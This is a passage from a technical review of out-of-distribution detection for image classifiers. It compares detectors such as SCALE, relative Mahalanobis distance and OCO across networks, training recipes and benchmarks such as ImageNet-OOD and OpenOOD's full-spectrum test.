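SCALE's lead disappears on other networks. Its average AUROC is 59.1% on EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, and 68.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, while RAS gets 83.8% and 81.5%. Both networks can have negative activations, so the sum of all activations may be small or negative, and r no longer measures how concentrated they are. SCALE's mathematical justification also assumes that activations on ID images have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than those on OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana found that this assumption failed in three of OpenOOD's four standard setups. SCALE can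 work without it, but good results on one network are weak evidence that SCALE will do well on another.

Other recent papers use the same OOD images but a different classifier. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) proposes OCO, a detector that splits an image into object-like parts and checks whether their predicted classes appeared together in training. OCO beats the detector OODD by 2.13 points of AUROC on a ViT-B/16 and by 0.71 on a DINOv2 model of similar size, which learned its features from unlabelled images. Each margin compares the two detectors on the same classifier, whereas comparing OCO's scores with SCALE's ResNet-50 scores would mix the effect of the detector with that of the network.

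### Does higher classification accuracy help?

Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC, which suggested that a better classifier would also be better at detecting new classes. OpenOOD's augmentation results seem to support this. Across the seven ResNet-50s in the augmentation table, the correlation between accuracy and near-OOD AUROC is 0.87 with MSP and 0.64 with ASH. But seven networks is a small sample, and their accuracies span only three points.

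The plankton results are compatible with the same idea. Of the nine network types, the three DenseNets had the highest classification accuracy, and one of them gave the best near-OOD AUROC for 15 of the 20 detectors that Han and colleagues tested on every type. But DenseNet features may suit these detectors for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The least accurate network, a vision transformer, gave the best near-OOD AUROC for two of the other five detectors.

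Zhang and colleagues also tested two transformers on ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, whose accuracies of 81.1% and 81.6% are about five points above the ResNet-50's. They found no clear improvement in OOD detection. ASH and ReAct performed much worse than on the ResNet-50, while RMDS performed better.

There is one simple way in which accuracy should help. A random ID image is correctly classified with probability a, the accuracy, so

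AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong)

where the two terms on the right compare OOD images with correctly and wrongly classified ID images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured both terms for 56 ResNet-50s. For MSP they average 90.72% and 67.70%, because a classifier is often unsure about the ID images it gets wrong. If nothing else changed, five more points of accuracy would add 0.05 × 23, or about 1.2 points of AUROC. For KNN the gain would be about 0.3 points. For Gram it would be practically zero.

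These effects are small. A change in training that alters the scores themselves can easily outweigh them, in either direction.

### A better recipe that made detection worse

Torchvision has a newer set of ResNet-50 weights that is about four points more accurate than the set OpenOOD uses. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) reports that the newer weights have a 12-point lower average AUROC on OpenOOD. It also reports similar declines for other convolutional networks and for transformers.

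The new recipe changes many things at once, so they trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet-200 with one change at a time. Random erasing, image transformations, longer training, a different weight decay and averaging of the weights made little difference. Two changes to the labels did most of the damage when the detector was max logit:

- **Label smoothing** moves a small part of the target probability from the correct class to the others.
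- **Mixup** blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion.

Label smoothing discourages large logits. If it spreads a tenth of the target probability evenly over 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The training loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

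Smaller logits don't have to hurt detection. If every image's top logit shrank by the same proportion, their order and the AUROC would stay the same. But Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and mixup shrink the top logits of ID images more than those of OOD images. Let s_ID and s_OOD be two positive top logits that shrink by fractions r_ID and r_OOD. The ID image still scores higher only if

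s_ID / s_OOD > (1 − r_OOD) / (1 − r_ID)

With made-up reductions of 40% for the ID image and 25% for the OOD image, the right-hand side is 0.75/0.60 = 1.25. An ID image whose top logit was 10% larger than the OOD image's before the reductions now ranks below it.

KNN ignores the logits, and none of the changes moved its AUROC by more than about a point. This suggested a low-compute repair, which Xiong and colleagues call AugDelete. It keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer, without label smoothing or mixup. AugDelete improves detection on a range of the newer torchvision models, and the models keep most of their extra accuracy.

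OpenOOD's augmentation results showed little sign of this problem. None of the seven ResNet-50s in that comparison used the full torchvision recipe, and the closest, RegMixup, adds mixed images to ordinary training rather than replacing it.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

The study by Krumpl and colleagues is a broader test because its networks share an architecture and a training set and differ only in how they were trained. The researchers ran 21 detectors on OpenOOD's five ImageNet OOD datasets, two sets of greyscale images (digits and clothing), and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a failed sensor. They retuned the detectors' settings for each network.

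The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists the average AUROC of every network over all detectors and datasets. Some of them are:

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55 | 70.62 |
| Standard | 76.19 | 89.07 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.37 | 79.02 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| Newer torchvision recipe | 80.92 | 74.33 |

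Supervised contrastive training, mixup and AugMix give almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by up to 10.7 points. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and blends the labels, has higher accuracy than all three and a much lower AUROC than AugMix. Only AugMix and AutoAugment, another augmentation method, beat the standard network's average.

Among networks at or below the standard accuracy, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38. Much of this correlation comes from adversarial training, which makes a network resist deliberately misleading changes to an image but lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Above the standard accuracy the correlation is −0.08, and over all the networks it is 0.04. The negative correlation is too weak to show that higher accuracy itself lowers AUROC, especially since the table includes clear examples of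 pairs of recipes with equal accuracy and very different AUROCs.

This largely resolves the conflict with Vaze and colleagues. Krumpl and colleagues point out that the earlier work varied architectures along with training and used few detectors. A correlation that holds across networks trained in similar ways can fail when a new training recipe changes the logits. The averages above include easy datasets, but Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall on the near-OOD datasets, with a smaller spread between networks.

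The standard ResNet-50 may also have an unfair advantage because researchers developed many of these detectors on it. SCALE, ASH and ReAct perform at or near their best there. SCALE has the best average rank over the 56 networks but does much worse on some of the modern recipes. Gram is more consistent and also ranks near the top, although its near-OOD AUROC is only 61.70% in OpenOOD's results. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation of Gram that includes features from earlier layers, so its low score in OpenOOD may be due more to the implementation than to the method.

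Finally, they split the variation in AUROC into its sources. The type of OOD data explains 34%, the detector alone 7% and the training recipe alone 10%. The particular pairing of detector and recipe explains 21%, so a ranking of detectors on one network can change substantially on another. Without the near-OOD datasets, the pairing's share rises to about a third. On near-OOD images, most detectors do poorly whichever recipe is used.

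## Why a classifier's scores miss closely related classes

On the standard ResNet-50, new detectors raised far-OOD scores much more than near-OOD scores. A post-hoc detector can use only what the classifier computes, and training does little to make a classifier compute the differences between a known class and a similar unknown class.

For an image with feature vector h, the classifier computes the logit of class k as

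z_k = w_k · h + b_k

and training lowers the average of −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label. This loss rewards features that raise the correct logit above the others. On ImageNet-1K, whiskers and flippers help separate a sea lion from a sports car. A feature that separates sea lions from fur seals earns nothing, because no label depends on it. Fur seals have whiskers and flippers too, so they get a high sea-lion logit, and a score based on the logits will tend to accept them.

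In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs, which it had not been trained on, almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. If two classes have the same distribution of features, any score computed from those features also has the same distribution for both, so it can't tell them apart.

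Classes can share features even when people wouldn't say they resemble each other. When Li and colleagues trained a small network only on cars and trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it did real trucks.

### The Galápagos fur seal

Bitterwolf and colleagues report results for each of the 64 classes in NINCO, their hand-checked OOD set. Their best detector combined a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance. Its FPR@95 averaged 27.5% over the classes but was 98% for Galápagos fur seals, slightly worse than the 95% expected from guessing.

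The networks often confused the fur seals with sea lions, but a network can learn to tell the two apart when its training labels distinguish them. A vision transformer trained to recognise the classes of ImageNet-21K, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of the same images "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion".

However, the transformer in the failed detector was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K before its final training on ImageNet-1K. The final training may have erased the distinction, or the features may have kept it while the Mahalanobis score gave it too little weight. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

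Some of the same detector's other errors look less excusable to a human. It accepted 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector looks at the features directly. It fits a Gaussian to the training features of each class, with a separate mean μ_k for every class and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. The log-density of a feature vector h under class k is

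log p_k(h) = −½ (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k) + constant

The constant is the same for every class because they share Σ. Finding the class with the highest density therefore means finding the smallest value of

MD_k(h) = (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

The detector rejects an image if even this smallest distance is large. (Strictly, MD_k is a squared distance.)

To see what can go wrong, split the distance along the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions in feature space. If l_d is the image's offset from the class mean in direction d, and λ_d is the variance of the training features in that direction, then

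MD_k(h) = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

For an ordinary ID image, each term averages about 1, whether or not its direction helps distinguish the classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the total averages about 2,048. If the features are Gaussian, the standard deviation of the total is √(2 × 2,048) = 64.

Now suppose a new class sits four standard deviations from the nearest class mean, all in one direction. A detector that used only that direction would have an AUROC of 99.5%. In the full sum, the offset adds just 16 to the average distance, and the AUROC is about

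Φ( 16 / √(4 × 2,048 + 64) ) = 57%

The other 2,047 directions drown out the useful one.

### Subtracting a background distance

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in a real network. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as OOD, average distances clearly differed between the two datasets in the 120 directions of greatest variance. The averages were similar in the remaining directions, which still made up much of the total distance.

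Their fix is to fit one more Gaussian, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0, to all the training features regardless of class. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

RMD_k(h) = MD_k(h) − MD_0(h)

where MD_0 is the distance to this overall Gaussian. Up to a constant, RMD_k equals −2 log(p_k(h)/p_0(h)). The score therefore measures how much better some class explains the image than the training data as a whole does.

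A two-dimensional example shows what the subtraction removes. Say there are two equally common classes with means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and each has variance 1 in both directions. The x direction separates the classes and the y direction doesn't. Over both classes together, the mean is (0, 0), the variance in x is 1 + 3² = 10, and the variance in y is still 1. For the class on the right,

MD = (x − 3)² + y²

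MD_0 = x²/10 + y²

RMD = (x − 3)² − x²/10

The y terms cancel. Four images, all closest to the class on the right, get these distances (higher means more OOD):

| Image | Position | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ID image | (3, 0) | 0 | −0.9 |
| ID image with an unusual background | (3, 2.5) | 6.25 | −0.9 |
| New class lying between the known ones | (1, 0) | 4 | 3.9 |
| New class that differs only in y | (3, 4) | 16 | −0.9 |

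Plain Mahalanobis distance gives the ID image with the odd background a higher OOD score than the new class at (1, 0). The relative distance orders these two correctly, but it misses the new class at (3, 4), which the plain distance detects easily. If fur seals map to (3, 0), where the sea lions are, both distances treat them as ID.

On OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, the correction makes a big difference with the standard ResNet-50. These are the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues measured:

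| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |

The near-OOD gain of more than 21 points means that plain Mahalanobis distance was using the features badly. But the improved version scores only about one point above MSP on each group, so on this network the features add little information beyond the top probability.

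Other fixes also suggest that much of the weakness came from the distance formula. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix, which raised a ResNet-18's average AUROC on OpenOOD's near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) attribute the weakness to the lengths of feature vectors, which vary too much to fit the Gaussian assumption. Scaling every vector to length 1 consistently improved Mahalanobis detectors across 44 models.

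The relative distance doesn't help every network. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' NINCO results, it raised the average AUROC from 75.8% to 85.0% on a ResNet-50 but lowered it from 95.0% to 94.0% on the best pretrained transformer. Ren and colleagues saw a similar drop after fine-tuning a pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100, from 94.4% with the plain distance to 93.1% with the relative one. They conjecture that fine-tuning on the labels leaves few useless directions to subtract.

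### Are detectors only noticing what is missing?

According to the familiarity hypothesis, a new object gets a low top logit mainly because it doesn't activate the features of known classes. Logit scores can therefore flag the object even if the network doesn't detect anything new about it.

Its proponents counted active features in a DenseNet trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. About ten features exceeded a threshold of 1 for images of known classes, but only about six did for images of the other four classes. They then blurred the objects in photographs from another dataset to see which features respond to the object and which to the background. For the new-class photograph with the lowest top logit, weak object features accounted for 6.2 points of the logit's shortfall from its usual value, while the other kinds of feature they tracked accounted for 1.3 points combined.

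New objects at the other end of the ranking had high logits and activated the object features more strongly than an average known object does, as the shared-features explanation predicts for a fur seal. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confuses a new class with a training class more confidently the more alike they are.

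The evidence for the hypothesis's other predictions is mixed. One prediction is that hiding a known object in an image should make the image look new. When the researchers blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, as expected.

Another prediction is that max logit should beat Mahalanobis distance, because max logit uses only the features relevant to each class. On the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, with a ResNet-34, max logit scored 73.2% and Mahalanobis distance 51.5%. But on Bitterwolf and colleagues' best pretrained transformer, Mahalanobis distance scored higher, at 95.0% to max logit's 92.5%. The large gain from subtracting a background distance also suggests a simpler explanation for the ResNet result.

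In the most useful test, the researchers trained one network on 10 CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same 10 plus 80 auxiliary classes, then tested both on 10 further classes. For both networks, the detector used the maximum of the original 10 logits as its score. The AUROC was 75.7% for the first network and 88.6% for the second. This supports the idea that a network learns finer features when it is trained to make finer distinctions, although the second network also saw nine times as many images, which may account for some of the gain.

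I accept most of the familiarity hypothesis and think it is compatible with the shared-features explanation. Under this hypothesis, a detector flags distant classes because they lack familiar features, so it misses closely related classes that have those features.

### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues go further and consider the whole approach misconceived, because neither distance-based nor logit-based detectors test directly whether an image comes from outside the known classes. A distance-based detector measures whether the image's features are far from the training features, and a logit-based one measures whether the classifier's choice among the known labels is uncertain.

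The mismatch produces errors in both directions. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several training classes, so low confidence in any single label is appropriate. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the ID images, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes from ImageNet-21K, was only about 60%. In the other direction, logit-based detectors did no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues point out, the stripes often belong to a zebra, which is a training class.

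Li and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from the features by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD features using examples of both. They call the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score irreducible, since no detector using the same features should beat a classifier trained with ID and OOD labels. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle made errors even with the largest DINOv2 model, where the gap was over 5%.

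Using only the directions that worked best for each OOD dataset raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so there is no way to choose the right directions from ID images alone.

The word "irreducible" is too strong. If the two known classes are at −3 and 3 on a line and a new class is at 0, a linear classifier's score can only increase toward one end of the line, so its AUROC is 50%. The distance to the nearest class mean, however, separates the new class almost perfectly. The oracle can also make the features seem better than they are. Lee and Kang showed that a detector fitted to a particular OOD dataset learns what that dataset looks like, so the oracle may be separating images by their source.

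The argument about missing information holds up better, and a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows it. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD values have mean 2 and the same variance. The best rule rejects high values, with an AUROC of Φ(2/√2), or 92%. If the OOD mean were −2, the best rule would reject low values, and the rule for +2 would score 8%. The ID data are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the rules. A cautious detector that rejects values far above or below 0 scores 86% either way, less than the best rule's 92% because it is designed without knowing where the OOD data lie.

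Li and colleagues also reject two popular remedies, one of which is adding a "none of these" class. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The other remedy is to measure uncertainty in the model's parameters. One objection is that this uncertainty vanishes with unlimited ID data, even though OOD images still exist. An experiment confirms this for a linear layer on fixed features. A more flexible model's predictions could remain uncertain in regions without data, so the objection doesn't rule out every such method.

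The argument is most convincing as an explanation of why no scoring rule is best everywhere. Uncertainty about the label still carries some information about whether a class is new, since an AUROC of 76% on near-OOD images is well above chance.

### Simplicity bias

Dai and colleagues propose that networks rely on a few easy local cues and ignore how the parts of a scene fit together. Their example is a picture of a dog and a shark in the ocean. An ordinary classifier made its prediction with 52.9% confidence, apparently because it focused on the dog. OCO, their co-occurrence detector, lowered the confidence to 20.8%.

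The example doesn't fit the usual near-OOD problem very well. The picture contains a dog, which is a training class, so it isn't OOD under Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition. And a fur seal on a beach has the same surroundings a sea lion would have.

Dai and colleagues take the existence of simplicity bias from earlier work and don't isolate it in an experiment. Their closest test removes parts of OCO in turn, with ImageNet-200 as the ID dataset. The figures are average AUROCs over all the OOD datasets, near and far:

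| Reconstruction loss | Co-occurrence score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 90.76 |
| No | Yes | 89.43 |
| Yes | No | 92.77 |
| Yes | Yes | 93.69 |

The reconstruction loss, which trains the object-like parts to reproduce the network's original features, accounts for two of the three points gained. The co-occurrence score adds less than one. The reconstruction loss makes the model keep information it doesn't need for classification, so it could be addressing the problem in the fur seal case, with no special role for scene context.

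The near-OOD results on ImageNet-1K are also inconsistent. With a supervised transformer, OCO averages 77.5% on SSB-hard and NINCO, against 74.6% for the detector OODD. With DINOv2, OODD leads by 78.8% to 76.7%. OODD collects likely OOD features from the test images as it runs, so the comparison isn't quite even. Still, if near-OOD errors came mainly from ignoring context, OCO should outperform OODD more consistently on these sets.

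### When the training images can't settle the question

Better features can't resolve every case, because a class's examples may not show where its boundary lies. ImageNet-1K's orangutan class lists several names, including *Pongo pygmaeus*, which refers only to the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits the word "orangutan" but not the Latin name, so Bitterwolf and colleagues don't count it as OOD. If every training photograph showed a Bornean orangutan, the photographs wouldn't show whether the class includes the Sumatran species.

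This becomes a serious problem when a class has many rare varieties. Suppose the ID data consist of 10,000 equally common varieties and the training set has 1,000 images. At least 90% of ID test images then show varieties absent from the training set, as do all the OOD images. If nothing distinguishes these ID images from the OOD images, a detector that accepts a share q of both wrongly rejects at least 0.9(1 − q) of all ID images and wrongly accepts q of OOD images. The two error rates add up to at least 90% for any q.

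Fang and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind in a 2022 conference paper, which Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm A, given n labelled ID examples S, satisfies

E_S[ R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h) ] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

Here D is a pair of ID and OOD distributions mixed in some proportion, R_D(h) is the expected loss of a rule h from wrong labels and missed OOD inputs, and the infimum is the lowest expected loss over all rules in the permitted family. The same bound ε(n) must hold for every D under consideration.

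The relevant theorem shows that OOD detection is not learnable across the full set of cases in which ID and OOD inputs never overlap, even though each case has a perfect boundary. It assumes infinitely many possible inputs and a family of rules with finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how complicated the family's boundaries can be. It also assumes that every input has at least one rule that rejects it, and that there is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

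Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showing that detection remains impossible in general even if the algorithm may use any rule and the number of examples may depend on the distribution.

These worst-case results rule out any method guaranteed to work for every possible boundary, but they don't show that a detector must fail on fur seals or on SSB-hard. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for that to help in practice.

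Extra assumptions make detection learnable. For example, Garov and Chaudhuri show that it is enough for every OOD input to lie more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input, an assumption that fits far-OOD data well. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows.

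For near-OOD classes, τ has to be smaller than the gap between the most similar known and unknown classes, but that gap can't be measured from the ID data. Covering the same region with a smaller τ also takes more examples. In ten dimensions, halving τ can multiply the number of examples by about 1,000 (2¹⁰).

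## Whether detectors respond to new classes or to changes in image style

Ahmed and Courville object that pairing unrelated datasets mixes a new class with a new image style. The same objection applies to hand-checked sets whose images come from outside ImageNet, such as NINCO and OpenImage-O. If a detector rejects one of these images, we can't tell from the score whether it responded to the class or the style.

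To separate the two effects, researchers need images of known classes that look unusual and images of new classes that look like ImageNet. Existing datasets supplied the first kind. ImageNet-R has 30,000 artworks, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and other corruptions to photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to supply the second kind.

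### How ImageNet-OOD holds the look constant

The new classes come from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K's. Yang and colleagues removed four kinds of class:

1. **Broader and narrower terms:** "frozen dessert" goes because ice cream is a training class.
2. **All organisms:** the class "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, a training class, but WordNet doesn't connect the two, so a search along the tree would miss the overlap.
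3. **Classes that a coarse classifier would treat as known:** an example is the cat shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. The researchers broadened each training class as far as they could without taking in another training class, and used these broader classes to exclude candidates.
4. **Classes that people can't tell apart:** violas look like violins, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver.

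After Yang and colleagues removed organisms and the relatives of training classes, 5,074 candidate classes remained. Comparing each with all 1,000 training classes would have taken about five million checks, so they looked only at classes that share a direct parent with a training class, as ovens and coffee makers do with the microwave. They spent 20 hours choosing classes and another six removing mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

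ImageNet-OOD excludes organisms, so it also lacks the fine-grained animals that were hardest for detectors in NINCO, such as the Galápagos fur seal, even though about 400 of ImageNet-1K's classes are animals. It can test whether a detector distinguishes an oven from a microwave, but not a fur seal from a sea lion.

### Drawings of known things against photographs of new ones

An image's distance from the training data could affect its score regardless of the type of shift, so Yang and colleagues controlled for it. They measured the distance from each image in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD to its closest ImageNet-1K image, using the features of a network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets of images at similar distances and computed each subset's AUROC against ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 classifier.

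More distant subsets were easier to detect, but at similar distances the energy score, ViM and ReAct detected renditions of known classes (ImageNet-R) more easily than photographs of new ones (ImageNet-OOD). Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each dataset's results. For the energy score, the line starts at an AUROC of about 86% for ImageNet-R and 77% for ImageNet-OOD. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for the energy score, but they do for MSP.

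The starting point of each line is an extrapolation to distance zero, so the nine-point gap may not hold at every distance. The matching also uses distances from a single network, and a cartoon and a photograph at the same distance under that network might be at different distances under another.

A single photograph shows the effect without any matching. A ResNet-50 recognised an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and all four detectors scored the photograph as more in-distribution than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked it above 95% of the new-class images. The energy score ranked it above only 84%, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%. Neither the class nor the prediction had changed, though one picture can't show how often this happens.

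They also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so they argue that every detector should score about 50%. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged heavily blurred ImageNet-C images as OOD and rated noisy images and ImageNet-R renditions as more in-distribution than ordinary photographs.

This check is weaker evidence against detectors such as KNN and ViM, which compare an image with the training images even when the network is untrained, and so can legitimately flag a blurred picture as unusual. The result for ImageNet-OOD itself is more useful. In the old dataset pairs, resizing artifacts let a simple smoothness score work as a detector, but tests with random networks revealed no comparable shortcut in ImageNet-OOD.

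### Nine detectors on thirteen networks

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues averaged AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The first two columns use ordinary ImageNet-1K images as ID. The last column uses ImageNet-R renditions as ID, so an AUROC below 50% there means that the detector usually scores a rendition of a known class as more OOD than a photograph of a new class.

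| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Max logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Max cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

ASH-B leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it slightly on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beats MSP by a full point. Among the images on which detectors disagreed most, Yang and colleagues found that ViM tended to reject pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B tended to reject pictures that contain text. OpenImage-O seems to contain more texture-like pictures than ImageNet-OOD, which would help ViM in particular.

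The ImageNet-OOD paper concludes that new detectors' earlier gains came largely from covariate shift. That is plausible, but ImageNet-OOD differs from OpenImage-O in class similarity as well as image source. Its classes are siblings of the training classes, so they are closer in meaning to them than OpenImage-O's are, and new detectors may gain less for that reason alone. A cleaner test would use distant classes from ImageNet-21K.

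ReAct's low scores may be partly due to its settings, which came from its developers' ImageNet experiments. On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, ReAct beats MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

Detectors that react to style reject many images that the classifier labels correctly. When each detector's threshold is set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP rejects 18% of correctly classified ordinary ImageNet images, and ViM rejects 22%. Among correctly classified ImageNet-R images, MSP rejects 42%, the energy score 61% and ViM 69%. On corrupted images, they reject 54%, 67% and 85%, respectively.

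### Do newer detectors gain only on misclassified images?

Yang and colleagues make a more surprising claim, that newer detectors improved on earlier benchmarks only by giving better scores to ID images that the classifier gets wrong. To check this, they split the ID images by whether the classifier was right, using the same weighted sum that relates accuracy to AUROC. These are the results with ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data:

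| Detector | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 54.7 | 86.4 |
| Max logit | 86.3 | 61.8 | 77.7 |
| Energy | 85.4 | 62.4 | 76.2 |

MSP's overall AUROC of 79.8% implies that the classifiers were right on about 78% of ID images. Switching to max logit therefore changes the overall AUROC by 0.78 × (−0.6), or −0.5 points, through correctly classified images and by 0.22 × 7.1, or +1.6 points, through misclassified ones. The whole gain on this dataset does come from misclassified images.

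ImageNet-1K has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer". Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a laptop a logit of 12 for both classes and 0 for all others. The photograph's top probability is only 50%, and the classifier may well choose the wrong label. Now suppose the classifier gives a gadget that belongs to none of its classes a logit of 9 for one class and 0 for the rest, so the gadget's top probability is 89%. MSP rates the gadget as more in-distribution than the laptop, while max logit correctly ranks the laptop higher.

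The word "only" is too strong, though. Yang and colleagues themselves attribute 71.6% of ViM's gain in detecting new classes to misclassified images, which leaves more than a quarter for correctly classified ones. A rough calculation suggests the claim is also too strong for ASH, which raised far-OOD AUROC on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 by 10.5 points over MSP. That network misclassifies 23.8% of ID images. If MSP's AUROC on those images was about 68%, the average that Krumpl and colleagues found over 56 ResNet-50s, then raising it to 100% would add only 0.238 × 32, or 7.6 points. Correctly classified images would have to account for at least the remaining three points or so.

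### OpenOOD's full-spectrum test

OpenOOD tests the same weakness by adding covariate-shifted images to the ID side and leaving the OOD side unchanged. On ImageNet-1K, the added images are:

- **ImageNet-C:** 10,000 images, drawn evenly from 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity.
- **ImageNet-R:** all 30,000 renditions.
- **ImageNet-V2:** 10,000 new photographs of the ImageNet-1K classes, gathered as a fresh test set.

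Together with the 45,000 ordinary test images, this makes 95,000 ID images, of which 53% are shifted. Zhang and colleagues report that most detectors lose more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. Since the OOD images are the same, the published scores also imply how each detector does on the shifted images alone:

full-spectrum AUROC = 0.474 × standard AUROC + 0.526 × AUROC on shifted images

This formula gives the last column below. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class, and GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients.

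| Detector | Standard near-OOD | Full-spectrum near-OOD | Shifted ID images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 47 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 50 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 53 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 | 60 |

MSP and SHE do no better than chance at distinguishing a shifted image of a known class from a photograph of a new one. MOS, which sorts the classes into eight broad groups, loses the least performance of all the methods. This may be because a cartoon dog can be hard to assign to a breed but still clearly be an animal, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

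Data augmentation helps here too. On a network trained with AugMix, SHE's full-spectrum near-OOD score rises by 8.45 points to 69.66%, the best Zhang and colleagues found on ImageNet-1K, while MSP gains only 2.35 points. All six augmentation methods raise SHE's near-OOD score, but five lower its far-OOD score, and AugMix leaves that score almost unchanged at 83.06%.

In 2026, Guglielmo and Masana used both full-spectrum benchmarks to test detectors that edit activations. ASH-S came first, ahead of their own RAS, which performed about as well as the others. SCALE, the best of these detectors on the standard ResNet-50 test, was no longer the best once the ID images included changes in style.

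In OpenOOD's test, every cartoon shows a known class, so a detector would gain points by accepting anything that looks drawn. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fixed this by using the same styles for ID and OOD images. Their ImageNet-X divides the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes, separating sibling classes wherever possible. For example, the Dalmatian is ID and the Great Pyrenees is OOD. ImageNet-FS-X applies the same split to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C.

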